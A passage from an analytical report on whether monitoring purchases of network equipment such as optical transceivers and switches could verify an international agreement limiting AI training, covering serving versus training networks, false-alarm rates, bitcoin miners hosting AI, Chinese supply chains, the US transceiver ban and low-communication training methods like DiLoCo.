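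Iraq's attempt to buy 60,000 aluminium tubes led to a false alarm. Officials intercepted a shipment in Jordan in 2001. Most American intelligence agencies judged that the tubes were for centrifuges, and the US government used them in its public case for war. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The tubes were 81 millimetres wide and 900 millimetres long, the same size as those in an artillery rocket that Iraq was already making from the same alloy. They were too narrow and their walls too thick to work well as centrifuge rotors without substantial changes.

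Supporters of the centrifuge theory replied that Iraq was paying too much and demanding too much precision for simple rockets, and that it was buying in secret. The secrecy was weak evidence, because United Nations sanctions prohibited Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose. International inspectors returned in late 2002 and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

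The tubes were nearly identical in the two cases, and both buyers concealed their purchases. The cases differed in how well the tubes fitted each possible use and in whether there was other evidence of an enrichment program. North Korea's tubes matched a specific centrifuge part, and Khan's trade supplied independent evidence. Iraq's tubes matched a rocket better than a centrifuge, and inspectors found none of the other equipment that an enrichment plant would need. American analysts had enough information before the war to see that the tubes fitted a rocket better, but most of them held the centrifuge explanation to a looser standard than the rocket explanation.

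An order of 100,000 fast transceivers for a supposed bitcoin mine would look more like the North Korean case, because they suit a large computer cluster and are useless for mining. The investigator would still have to ask whether the owner had a lawful reason to build such a cluster, and to look for the accelerators, servers and cooling equipment that should accompany it.

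## The objection that ordinary clouds buy the same equipment

An order for 100,000 fast transceivers shows that somebody is building a large computer cluster. Sceptics of network monitoring accept this, but point out that building one is usually legal. Cloud companies, AI developers and research centres do it openly, and most of them would probably obey an agreement on AI training. If a customs office flagged every large buyer of 400-gigabit switches, it would mostly flag organisations like these.

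Monitoring could still work if lawful clusters needed a different kind of network. Many of them run finished models for users, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume takes far less communication than training. A dense network would then be suspicious at a site whose operator claimed only to serve users. The sceptics reply that the largest models now need dense networks for serving too.

### Why serving a large model takes fast links

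A language model answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and caches intermediate results for every token. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, consulting the cache at each step. Prefill is limited mainly by arithmetic speed and decode by memory speed, so operators often run the two phases on separate machines. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this separation as the emerging standard for commercial services.

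The separation means the cache has to be sent over the network. According to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the cache takes up about 516 kilobytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 70 kilobytes for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model designed to keep it small. A prompt of 100,000 tokens produces about 52 gigabytes of cache for the Llama model. A 400-gigabit link could carry that in about a second, while a 10-gigabit link would need about 40 seconds.

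This traffic does not use the full speed of a modern network, because the prefill machines can send the results of one layer while they calculate the next. Licker and colleagues tested this with 400 gigabits per second per accelerator. Sending a layer's cache took about 30 percent as long as calculating it for short prompts and 5 percent as long for very long ones, so links a third as fast would have been enough.

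Expert traffic is more demanding. Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast DeepSeek-V3 could write if every accelerator held one expert and handled 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as a list of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. In every layer, an accelerator must therefore move

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes,

or about 6 megabytes. A 400-gigabit link needs 121 microseconds for this. The system alternates between two batches, so that one can communicate while the other computes, which makes 242 microseconds per layer. Over 61 layers, that comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens per second for each user. With the links inside an Nvidia rack of 72 accelerators, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. With 10-gigabit links it would be less than two, which is slower than most people read.

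Operators do serve models across many networked accelerators. DeepSeek has used units of 32 accelerators for prefill and 144 for decode, joined by 400-gigabit InfiniBand, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). *ExpertPlex* (2026) cites another DeepSeek-V3 unit with 320 accelerators for decode alone. Huawei's own system uses 160 Ascend chips for decode, each made of two processors, so that every processor holds a single expert. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a service running on 128 Nvidia H200s, where communication between servers takes up much of the time.

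DeepSeek spread the model's experts over only 64 accelerators during training, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). By that measure, serving the model took a wider network than training it.

According to Juniper's *Inference Requirements*, part of the network maker's design guide, serving a model commonly produces mostly requests and responses on the front-end network. This is plausible for a smaller model that fits in one server, but a cloud that rents out the largest models cannot rely on its traffic following this pattern.

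### Reinforcement learning and scientific computing

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving. The model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most of the accelerators may be generating text at any given moment, as they were in the Beam model's training.

The accelerators that generate text need the new parameters after each training update. Licker and colleagues sent a model's trillion parameters from 256 training accelerators to 128 generating ones in about 1.3 seconds. Earlier systems took between 10 and 100 seconds for models of similar size, mainly because they sent everything through a single accelerator's network card. The improvement came from using all the cards at once, so a developer with an ordinary dense network can get it through software,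 without buying anything an investigator could notice.

A site built for reinforcement learning may therefore buy much the same equipment as one that serves users. An agreement would also have to specify whether the generated text counts towards a limit on training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that generating data could become most of the cost of training, in which case restricting only the parameter updates would leave most of the work unrestricted.

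Scientific supercomputers are another lawful reason to buy fast networks. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells, and chips handling neighbouring cells must exchange results at every time step. The American supercomputer Frontier has about 37,600 GPUs, each with a 200-gigabit network card. JUPITER in Germany has roughly 24,000 accelerators with 200-gigabit InfiniBand links. These links are slower than those in the newest AI clusters, but they can carry several times Llama 3's average data-parallel traffic. Scientists also use both machines to train AI models.

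Supercomputers of this size are a smaller problem for a verifier than clouds. There are few of them, and governments usually announce and pay for them, so an inspectorate could list them individually. But the overlap with commercial equipment is growing. Huawei advertises one network for serving, training, simulation and data analysis.

### What a training site buys that a serving site may not

Serving a model requires dense links inside each unit of a few dozen to a few hundred accelerators, but little bandwidth between units, because one user's answer does not depend on another's. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a unit of 72 accelerators serving a DeepSeek model needs about 1.4 megabytes per second for prompts and answers. In conventional training, each copy of the model would exchange around 100 gigabytes per second with the others.

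The estimate leaves out caches. If prefill and decode ran in different units, the 7-gigabyte cache from a 100,000-token DeepSeek prompt would take over 80 minutes to transfer at 1.4 megabytes per second. An operator would have to keep both phases in one unit or pay for faster links between units. The gap is still enormous, so a company that only wanted to serve models could save money on the upper layers of its network.

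Whether that saving would appear in purchase records depends on the design. The table compares four ways to connect 16,384 accelerators in the back-end network, using 64-port switches and fibre with a transceiver at each end.

| Back-end layout | Accelerators that one network joins | Switches | Transceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks of 72 with no scale-out network | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight separate two-layer networks, each for 256 servers | 2,048 | 768 | 65,536 |
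| Eight parallel two-layer networks, each reaching all 2,048 servers | 16,384 | 768 | 65,536 |
| One three-layer network | 16,384 | 1,280 | 98,304 |

The extreme cases are easy to distinguish. A company that bought racks of 72 accelerators with almost no optics for the back-end network could serve many models but would struggle to train a very large one in the conventional way. If it had instead bought a full third network layer, it would have paid for capacity that serving does not need.

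The middle two layouts use identical equipment. In the layout with separate networks, all eight network cards in a server connect to the same network, which suits serving models. In the parallel layout, each card connects to a different network, so every network reaches every server and one training job can span the site. Data can move between the parallel networks over the NVLink connections inside a server. Even a complete list of purchases would not show which of the two layouts a site uses, though an inspector could find out by following the cables.

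Zhao and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's parallel layout costs about $4,400 per accelerator, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer network, so companies have a commercial reason to choose it. DeepSeek built it for only about 2,000 accelerators, but OpenAI's much larger training network also has two layers. The lack of a third layer is therefore poor evidence that a site only serves users.

Oversubscription is also a poor guide, since Meta trained Llama 3 on a network with a heavily oversubscribed top layer. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that prompts and answers need less than a millionth of a 400-gigabit link per accelerator. An investigator could rule out conventional training only if the operator reduced capacity between units far more than companies normally do.

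Many clouds do not want to reduce network bandwidth, because they sell the same accelerators to different customers. CoreWeave's *5 Lessons from Building a Multi-plane Network Fabric for Agentic AI* describes one network design, without oversubscription, for training, serving and AI agents. The company uses it across more than 50 data centres. Cisco sells the server in one of its AI cluster designs for training, fine-tuning and inference.

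Google has gone furthest in separating training from serving. In April 2026 it announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for serving. The training chips form groups of up to 9,600 in a torus, and a network called Virgo can join up to a million training chips, as Vahdat explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. Google Cloud describes Virgo as a two-layer network without oversubscription. The serving chips form groups of up to 1,152 in a layout called Boardfly. According to Converge Digest, data crosses at most seven links between any two chips in a 1,024-chip Boardfly system, compared with 16 in a torus.

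An inspector at a Google site could learn something from finding only Boardfly groups. But Google builds these systems largely for itself, so customs records would reveal less about Google than they do about Nvidia's customers. Vahdat also notes that both chips can run various workloads, and Tom's Hardware reports that Google also connects Nvidia racks to Virgo.

Future serving sites might be easier to recognise. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) points out that operators know which accelerators will need to communicate when they set up a decode system. They could connect those groups with fixed optical paths instead of a network that joins any chip to any other. If operators adopted this widely, a general-purpose network at a serving site would be harder to explain. For now, training and serving sites often differ in their cabling and software,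 which purchase records do not show.

### How often a flag would be right

The damage from this overlap depends on how many innocent buyers a test flags. All the rates in the following example are hypothetical. Suppose that one buyer in 1,000 is violating the agreement and that the test flags 90 percent of violators. If f is the share of innocent buyers that it also flags, the chance that a flagged buyer is a violator is

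(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + f × 0.999).

Among 10,000 cloud companies, there would be 10 violators, and the test would flag nine of them. If it also flagged 5 percent of the 9,990 innocent companies, it would produce about 500 false alarms. Only about 2 percent of the flagged companies would be violators.

Among 10,000 bitcoin mines, the same test might flag only 0.1 percent of innocent owners, because mining needs none of this equipment. It would produce nine correct flags and about ten false ones, so about 47 percent of flags would be correct. The equipment and detection rate are the same in both cases, but the results differ because fast networking is rare among innocent mines and common among ordinary clouds.

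Even a 5 percent false-positive rate is optimistic for clouds if the test is whether a company bought fast switches. Nearly every AI cloud would be flagged, so a flag would add almost no information. To reach 5 percent, the verifier would have to look for something less common, such as far more transceivers than the declared accelerators could use. But lawful designs vary so widely that this comparison is unreliable, and a stricter threshold would miss more violators.

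### Bitcoin miners that host AI

Several large American mining companies now also rent their facilities to AI companies, so the mining figure's assumption that mines do nothing else no longer holds for them. They already have land, grid connections and cooling, and AI companies pay well for all three. This business usually appears in their accounts as colocation (renting out space and power for a customer's computers) or as leases for high-performance computing (HPC).

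Core Scientific billed customers for 485 megawatts of colocation in the third quarter of 2026 (NewsBTC, *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks*, 2026). That is enough power for more than 300,000 H100s. At TeraWulf, HPC leases made up about 83 percent of sales in the same quarter, while digital asset revenue fell 69.5 percent from a year earlier (EconoTimes, *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales*, 2026). Cipher Digital recorded its first HPC lease revenue that quarter and extended the lease at its Barber Lake site to 20 years (NewsBTC, *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape*, 2026).

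Riot Platforms is still mainly a miner. It produced 1,637 bitcoin in the third quarter and earned $116 million from mining, compared with $18.4 million from data centres. But on 4 November 2026 it announced a 15-year lease of 910 megawatts at Corsicana, Texas, to an unnamed AI developer. The first 400 megawatts are due in September 2027 and the last 310 in July 2028, according to Riot's press release, as summarised in 品傳媒's *Riot與前沿AI實驗室簽910MW、15年租約 長期合約營收達380億美元* (2026). Including earlier contracts, Riot has leased out 1,151 megawatts. It sold 20,264 bitcoin in the first nine months of the year, mainly to pay for data centres, according to NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B* (2026).

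The Corsicana lease alone could bring roughly 700,000 to 3.5 million fast transceivers to the site, based on the earlier estimates for a 100-megawatt cluster. The tenant would probably buy them, since colocation customers normally supply their own computers. The invoice would then name an AI company or its supplier as the buyer, but the delivery address would be a bitcoin miner's site. An investigator who searched for miners' purchases might find nothing, and one who searched for deliveries to mines would raise a false alarm. Companies often keep such deals confidential, so the tenant's anonymity would not be suspicious.

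Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 mines lawfully host AI and that the test flags all of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of ordinary mines, so there are about 1,009 false alarms and nine correct flags. The chance that a flag means a violation falls from 47 percent to less than 1 percent, which is lower than the chance for clouds.

An agreement could prevent most of these false alarms by requiring miners to declare their AI tenants. If 950 of the 1,000 hosts did so and the verifier set them aside, the remaining 50 hosts and nine ordinary mines would produce 59 false alarms, and about 13 percent of flags would be real violations. If all the hosts declared their tenants, that figure would return to about 50 percent. The verifier should therefore compare the equipment with what the owner says about the site.

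This also limits hosting as a cover story. The owner of the imagined 130-megawatt mine could say that the equipment belongs to a lawful AI tenant, but a site of that size should then have been declared. If the owner declares it late, inspectors can ask for the lease, the tenant's name and the number of accelerators. A violator could still hide extra accelerators among those of a real tenant, and the verifier would then again face the harder problem of a cloud that understates its size.

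### What a flag has to justify

Supporters of monitoring can accept all these numbers and reply that a flag only has to justify a question or an inspection, not prove a violation. In the cloud example, inspectors would visit about 1,000 sites for every violator if they chose sites at random, but only about 56 if they visited only flagged sites. For mines that only mine, inspectors would need to visit about two flagged sites per violator.

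Five hundred visits to clouds would be a lot of work, but the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out around 3,000 verification visits a year at nuclear sites. Most AI cases might not need a visit, since an honest cloud company could explain an unusual order with a construction schedule or a customer contract. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a similar procedure for limits on network traffic, in which an operator can demonstrate unusual needs and negotiate a higher threshold.

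A second test would also help the inspectorate decide which sites to inspect. If it flagged 90 percent of violators and 5 percent of innocent clouds, and its errors were independent of the first test's, a cloud flagged by both would have about a 25 percent chance of being a violator. A mismatch between a site's power use and its declared accelerators might work as the second test, if the same false paperwork could not explain both results.

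The reply is more convincing for mines than for clouds because a mine is easier to check. An inspector who finds rows of AI servers at a supposed mine has disproved the owner's story within an hour. The inspector already expects to find AI servers at a cloud, and so has to count them and learn what they have been running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technical checks that do not exist yet, but cloud companies would be reluctant to grant that much access on the basis of a flag that is wrong 98 percent of the time.

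## The objection that a state can make its own equipment

Customs offices only record goods that cross a border. If a factory in Suzhou makes 100,000 transceivers and trucks them to a data centre elsewhere in China, the transceivers will not appear in any trade statistics, bills of lading or export licences. How serious this gap is depends on which countries can make network equipment and whether any of them can make all of it.

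### Who makes the parts

China leads in transceivers. Cignal AI, a market research firm, puts worldwide revenue from optical components for data communication at $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. InnoLight's share was $2.6 billion, or 34 percent, up from 25 percent a year earlier, and Eoptolink's was $1.1 billion. Together with HG Genuine, a subsidiary of Huagong Tech, they had 51 percent of the market. All suppliers headquartered in China had about 60 percent. Applied Optoelectronics, an American competitor, had revenue of $81 million.

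TrendForce, another research firm, measures manufacturing capacity instead of revenue. According to I-Connect007, it estimates that Chinese module makers will have about 56 percent of the world's contract manufacturing capacity in 2026, and that three companies that export to North America will have about 46 percent. Counterpoint Research, which counts units, found that Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of all optical transceivers in 2025, as Kwon (2026) reports in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*.

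These figures describe Chinese companies, which also have factories abroad, so they overstate what China could make at home if its borders closed. They also don't show how many modules stay in China. Cignal AI estimates that American cloud giants account for more than 60 percent of InnoLight's business.

Transceivers are only one part of a network, and China's position in the others varies. The table gives a rough picture.

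| Part | Leading suppliers | Supply from Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | InnoLight, Eoptolink (China); Coherent (US) | More than half the world market |
| High-speed lasers | Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom (US); Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) | Growing, but weak at the highest speeds |
| Signal-processing chips | Marvell, Broadcom (US) | Little at the highest speeds |
| Switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia (US) | Huawei for its own systems, Centec at lower speeds |
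| Network cards | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD (US) | Huawei and some smaller companies |
| Optical fibre | YOFC, Hengtong (China); Corning (US); Prysmian (Italy) | The largest national industry |

The signal-processing chip inside the transceiver repairs electrical signals that become distorted at high speed. Taiwanese factories make most of these chips and most of the fastest switch chips, even when an American company designs them.

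### Whose purchases leave a trail

The objection hardly applies to a country without any of these industries. It has to import every part in the table, and its suppliers' export records would show the equipment even if its own customs office published nothing. Building an industry to avoid these imports would be slow. In Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*, two equipment vendors said that even a rushed effort to make transceivers in the United States would take two to three years, and that moving the whole supply chain there could take five to ten.

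The United States designs many of the most advanced parts but imports most of its transceivers. One vendor said that nobody makes them there "at any volume". American purchases therefore leave clear records, many of them held by Chinese companies.

The objection is strongest for China, which has the module factories, the fibre and at least one company, Huawei, that builds complete AI systems with its own network. China is also one of the two countries that any agreement on AI training would most need to cover.

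China could also equip a hidden cluster in a friendly country. Mirror statistics exposed Russia's imports because many of its trading partners kept publishing their figures. If both the exporter and the importer left a shipment out of their records, there would be no discrepancy to find.

Vendor data could still cover equipment that stays in the country if an agreement required manufacturers to report domestic sales as well as exports. Three companies have half the market, so inspectors could also visit the main factories and compare production with reported sales. But a government that wanted to hide a cluster could order its manufacturers to falsify their reports. Inspectors could check reported exports against foreign import records, but they would have nothing equivalent for domestic sales.

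### Parts that China still imports

Defenders of network monitoring can reply that Chinese transceivers usually contain foreign parts. Cignal AI writes that most high-end lasers come from factories outside China, and Kwon reports that Chinese companies make only a small share of some advanced optical parts themselves. A verifier might therefore be able to track imports of lasers into China.

A vendor quoted by Fierce Network said that "most lasers come through China", which seems to contradict Cignal AI, but both can be right because lasers from American and Japanese factories go to China for assembly into modules. Laser imports are therefore poor evidence of a hidden cluster, since most of the lasers leave China again inside exported transceivers. To estimate how many stayed, a verifier would have to subtract exports from imports, and both numbers are very large.

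Suppose that Chinese factories make 40 million fast modules a year and export 30 million (both numbers are invented). If the verifier knew each figure to within 5 percent, between 6.5 million and 13.5 million modules could have stayed in China. The 7 million modules in that range would be enough to connect more than a million accelerators, even at six modules each.

Lasers are also easy to smuggle or stockpile. An 800-gigabit transceiver commonly sends eight streams of data, each with its own laser, so a 100-megawatt cluster with 390,000 of them would contain about three million lasers. But each laser is less than a millimetre long, and a wafer a few inches across holds thousands.

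Chinese suppliers are also improving. The lasers that are hardest to make have a built-in modulator, which switches the light on and off or varies its brightness. Newer transceivers often use silicon photonics, in which a simpler laser shines steadily and a separate silicon chip modulates the light. One steady laser can supply several data streams. The Chinese company Yuanjie was selling steady lasers in volume in 2025, although its fastest lasers with built-in modulators were at an earlier stage. Import records for lasers would miss any transceiver that used Yuanjie's lasers.

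Switch chips are harder to replace. In 2025 the fastest chip from Centec, a Chinese specialist, could handle 25.6 terabits per second, a quarter of the capacity of Broadcom's newest. At 400 gigabits per port, that is 64 ports instead of 256. A fat-tree network connecting 32,768 accelerators needs 384 switches in two layers if each switch has 256 ports, but 2,560 switches in three layers if each has 64. The third layer also raises the number of transceivers by half. Slower Chinese chips would therefore make a large cluster more expensive, but they would not prevent a state from building one.

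The United States and Japan also depend on China. TrendForce warns that China could restrict exports of wafers of indium phosphide, the material used to make the fastest lasers. Cignal AI adds that China supplies packaging, substrates and small optical parts. If both sides shared their export records, China could learn something about laser production in the United States and Japan, and those two countries could learn something about module production in China.

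### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a cluster built largely from Chinese equipment. It has 384 Ascend 910C accelerators in 48 servers. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes three types of network in the system, including a scale-up network that joins all the accelerators.

Each Ascend 910C has only about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, according to TrendForce's *Huawei to Unveil CloudMatrix 384* (2025), so Huawei uses more of them. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* lists the whole CloudMatrix 384 system at 300 petaflops (300 million billion operations per second) in a common 16-bit format, compared with 180 for Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200 accelerators.

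The larger number of chips requires different cabling. Nvidia fits 72 accelerators in one rack, close enough together for copper to connect them all. Huawei's system spans 16 racks, 12 for servers and four for switches, and copper cannot carry signals that far at these speeds. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the system uses optics for all its links, with 14 transceivers per accelerator.

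The figure of 14 transceivers per accelerator agrees with Huawei's description of the scale-up network. Each of the 48 servers contains seven switch chips, each with 16 links to a second layer of switches, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. That makes 48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376 links, which matches the second layer's 112 chips with 48 ports each. Fourteen transceivers for each of 384 accelerators is also 5,376. An optical link needs a transceiver at each end, so each transceiver probably carries two links.

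The scale-out network, which connects the system to others like it, needs another 1,536 transceivers, according to the technology site BestHub. That is four per accelerator, which matches the formula for a two-layer network. The total is 6,912, or 18 per accelerator. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, in Tom's Hardware, gives the same total. It describes 800-gigabit modules, but heise online gives a speed of 400 gigabits for the optical connections.

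Most of the scale-out networks described earlier use between 1.5 and six transceivers per accelerator. The difference is larger per unit of computing power, because each Ascend is less powerful. CloudMatrix has about 23 transceivers per petaflop, roughly 10 to 40 times the 0.6 to 2.4 that a GB200 rack would have.

The owner of the imagined 130-megawatt bitcoin mine would need about 330 of these Huawei systems to match the computing power of 100,000 H100s. They would contain about 127,000 accelerators, 148,000 scale-up switch chips and 2.3 million transceivers. At the prices quoted earlier for a 400-gigabit module, the transceivers would cost between $450 million and $2.3 billion. Chinese-headquartered suppliers earned about $4.6 billion in a single quarter, so they could supply such a cluster without disrupting their exports much.

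This cluster would have far more network equipment than one built from Nvidia's chips, but the equipment might not appear in customs records at all. Import records for components could also fail to reveal it. Tom's Hardware identifies the transceivers as linear pluggable optics, which have no signal-processing chip and rely on circuits at either end of the link to repair the signal. A verifier would therefore have one fewer foreign part to track.

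A home-made cluster would use more power. One CloudMatrix system draws an estimated 500 to 560 kilowatts, so 330 of them would draw about 165 to 185 megawatts before cooling. The 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts for the whole site. The home-made cluster would therefore be easier to see from a satellite, and its owner would have to explain a larger electricity supply. An inspector inside the building would also be very unlikely to overlook millions of transceivers.

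In September 2025 Huawei announced two much larger systems. The Atlas 950, planned for late 2026, will have up to 8,192 accelerators in 160 cabinets, and the Atlas 960, planned for late 2027, will have up to 15,488. Optical links join the cabinets. At the CloudMatrix ratio of 14 transceivers per accelerator, the scale-up network of one Atlas 950 would need about 115,000 transceivers. The real number is probably lower because chips in the same cabinet can use electrical links, so a verifier could not safely apply that ratio to the Atlas 950.

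### The planned American ban on Chinese transceivers

The United States has been preparing a ban that depends on knowing who made a transceiver. The difficulties with this ban suggest how well a verifier could trace modules that are rebranded or made in third countries.

In June 2026 the Pentagon added InnoLight to its list of Chinese military companies, which restricts purchases by government contractors. On 4 August Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. American officials fear that Beijing could use them to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centres. Cignal AI considers this fear unfounded, since a transceiver does not store or analyse the data that passes through it.

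*China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026), published in September, referred to rules that were separate from the plan, though it made the plan seem less likely. Those rules, set out in the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) and adopted in July, prohibit approval of new devices that contain digital components from certain companies on the Covered List, a register of equipment and services that the government considers a security risk. The FCC had not put InnoLight on that list.

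Officials were still preparing the ban on 11 November, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026). Microsoft and several trade groups were lobbying against it. The officials were considering a version that would apply only to 3.2-terabit-per-second modules, which manufacturers do not expect to produce in large numbers until 2028. A bill introduced in September is narrower and would keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems.

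One of the lobbyists' arguments supports the case for network monitoring. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council said that AI chips already bought by cloud companies could sit unused without transceivers to connect them. He has an interest in making the ban sound harmful, but the companies' alarm suggests they have no easy substitute.

The FCC's main difficulty is deciding which modules count as Chinese. InnoLight has been adding factories in Thailand and Indonesia, and it does business outside China under the brand TeraHop. Cignal AI asks whether a TeraHop module made in Malaysia with an American signal-processing chip and American optics would count as Chinese, and what would happen if Cisco put its own label on an InnoLight module. InnoLight could easily avoid a rule based on the country of manufacture by moving assembly, but a rule based on the company would apply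 wherever it builds.

The FCC's guidance treats a company as a producer if it has substantial responsibility for any major stage of a device's creation, including design and assembly, so one device can have several producers. Applying this guidance requires information that the FCC mostly does not collect. For example, a company can put its own brand on an approved device and obtain a separate identification number for it, and the FCC's files need not link the new number to the original one.

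Two recent cases show the consequences. In February 2024, researchers disclosed security flaws in doorbell cameras from Eken. Twelve days later, Converge Beauty obtained new numbers for electrically identical cameras, in a filing that Eken employees signed. In July 2026, the FCC accused the drone maker Odyssey Robot of falsely claiming that its products were American-made. The FCC discovered the problem only because Odyssey had named an American assembler, which the rules did not require, and the assembler denied doing the work.

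The FCC has asked for comments on a remedy that would require applicants to list the components of each device, with the maker, the place of production and the share of the value from each place. The FCC estimates the cost at up to $10,000 per product and might limit the requirement to critical components such as semiconductors and optical transceivers. The lists would describe product models, so a verifier could use them to learn what a switch contains but not where any individual switch is.

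A verifier's task is easier than the FCC's in one respect, because a module counts towards a cluster whatever country it comes from. But relabelling would interfere with tracking by serial number. If InnoLight reported its modules' serial numbers and another company then reprogrammed and rebranded the modules, inspectors at a declared site would find serial numbers that weren't on InnoLight's list, and the modules InnoLight had reported would seem to have disappeared. An agreement would have to cover companies' foreign factories and require companies to report relabelling.

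A successful ban could also weaken the purchase records it depends on. TrendForce expects pressure from Washington to push American data centres towards manufacturers outside China. If the United States eventually made its own transceivers, China would lose the records that now show American purchases, and each country could equip a cluster without importing transceivers from the other.

### Copper racks and optics inside switches

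TrendForce also expects the pressure to speed up adoption of co-packaged optics, which convert signals to light in the same package as the switch chip, and near-packaged optics, which do so close to the chip on the circuit board.

Building optics into the switches would have a large effect on trade records. The cluster described earlier, with 41,472 accelerators and 1,440 co-packaged switches, needs about 41,000 transceivers, while a conventional three-layer network would need about 249,000. The 1,440 switches, all from one supplier, replace some 200,000 transceivers that might have come from several.

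This could make an importing country easier to monitor, because Nvidia and Broadcom are the main developers of such switches and a verifier would need to see fewer order books. But falsely describing a few shipments would hide much more equipment. The change may have no effect in China, where companies can continue to use ordinary modules.

Some separate optical parts would remain. Lasers wear out and work poorly when hot, so designers usually put them in replaceable modules at the front of the switch. Cignal AI expects that the American ban would cover new laser modules assembled in China. Inspectors could count the modules in a switch, but each module serves several ports, and the number of ports per module would depend on the switch.

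Copper has a similar effect on the scale-up network. The copper cables in Nvidia's rack do roughly what 5,376 transceivers do in Huawei's system, but they ship as part of the rack, so an investigator would see only the transceivers between racks.

The same number of transceivers can therefore indicate very different amounts of computing power. A delivery of 100,000 would be enough for about 5,600 accelerators in CloudMatrix systems, or 100,000 accelerators with co-packaged switches. If the latter were GB200s, they would have nearly 60 times as much computing power as the CloudMatrix accelerators. Part numbers for the switches or servers would usually show which design the buyer had chosen, but if the cluster and all its parts were Chinese, the invoices with those numbers would stay in China.

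## The objection that training can be spread over slow links

A hidden cluster would leave fewer records if it needed much less network equipment. Conventional training needs a dense network because all copies of the model exchange gradients at every step. Researchers have developed methods in which the copies exchange data far less often, and these methods now work well enough to weaken the premise behind network monitoring.

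*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. A large company can spread one training run over several of its own data centres, or a community of volunteers can train a model together over the internet. A government or company with a hidden project would resemble the large company, because it would own its chips and not need to recruit anyone.

### Local steps and an averaged update

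In low-communication training, the developer divides the chips into groups and gives each group a complete copy of the model. All the groups start from the same parameters. Each one then trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps, known as local steps, and ends up with slightly different parameters from the others. If θ stands for the starting parameters and θₘ for those that group m has reached, the average change across M groups is

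Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)].

Every group uses Δ to update the starting parameters and begins the next round from the result.

Δ contains one number for each parameter, so each exchange is about as large as in conventional training. But exchanges happen only once every H steps, which cuts average traffic by roughly a factor of H.

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known version, DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), in 2023. They added momentum to the shared update, so that part of the change from earlier rounds carries over into the next. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produced much better models than plain averaging. Epoch AI's survey *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo worked with up to 500 local steps and only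 a small loss in performance.

The original DiLoCo reduced average traffic but not the peak, because each group still sent its whole update at once and waited for the result. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times, while the chips continue to train. It also shortens each number in the update to four bits. Epoch AI estimates the combined reduction in bandwidth at about a hundredfold.

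### Google's test across four regions

Streaming DiLoCo still makes all the groups wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement. Each group sends fragments of its model to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program combines the fragments that have arrived, without waiting for late ones, and sends the result back. In the experiments, the groups synchronised one of the model's 24 fragments at each step, so each fragment was synchronised once every 24 steps.

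Google's main motive was reliability. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. Conventional training did useful work 58 percent of the time, even when it could continue without the broken parts. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88 percent. Developers of very large models therefore have a commercial reason to improve these methods, even if no one wants to evade a rule.

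The most striking bandwidth figures also come from a simulation of training a model with 5 billion parameters. It calculates how fast the links between sites must be for the chips to spend 95 percent of their time computing.

| Link speed needed (Gb/s) | Two sites, 1-second steps | Eight sites, 1-second steps | Eight sites, 5-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional data parallelism | 113 | 198 | 40 |
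| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.68 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

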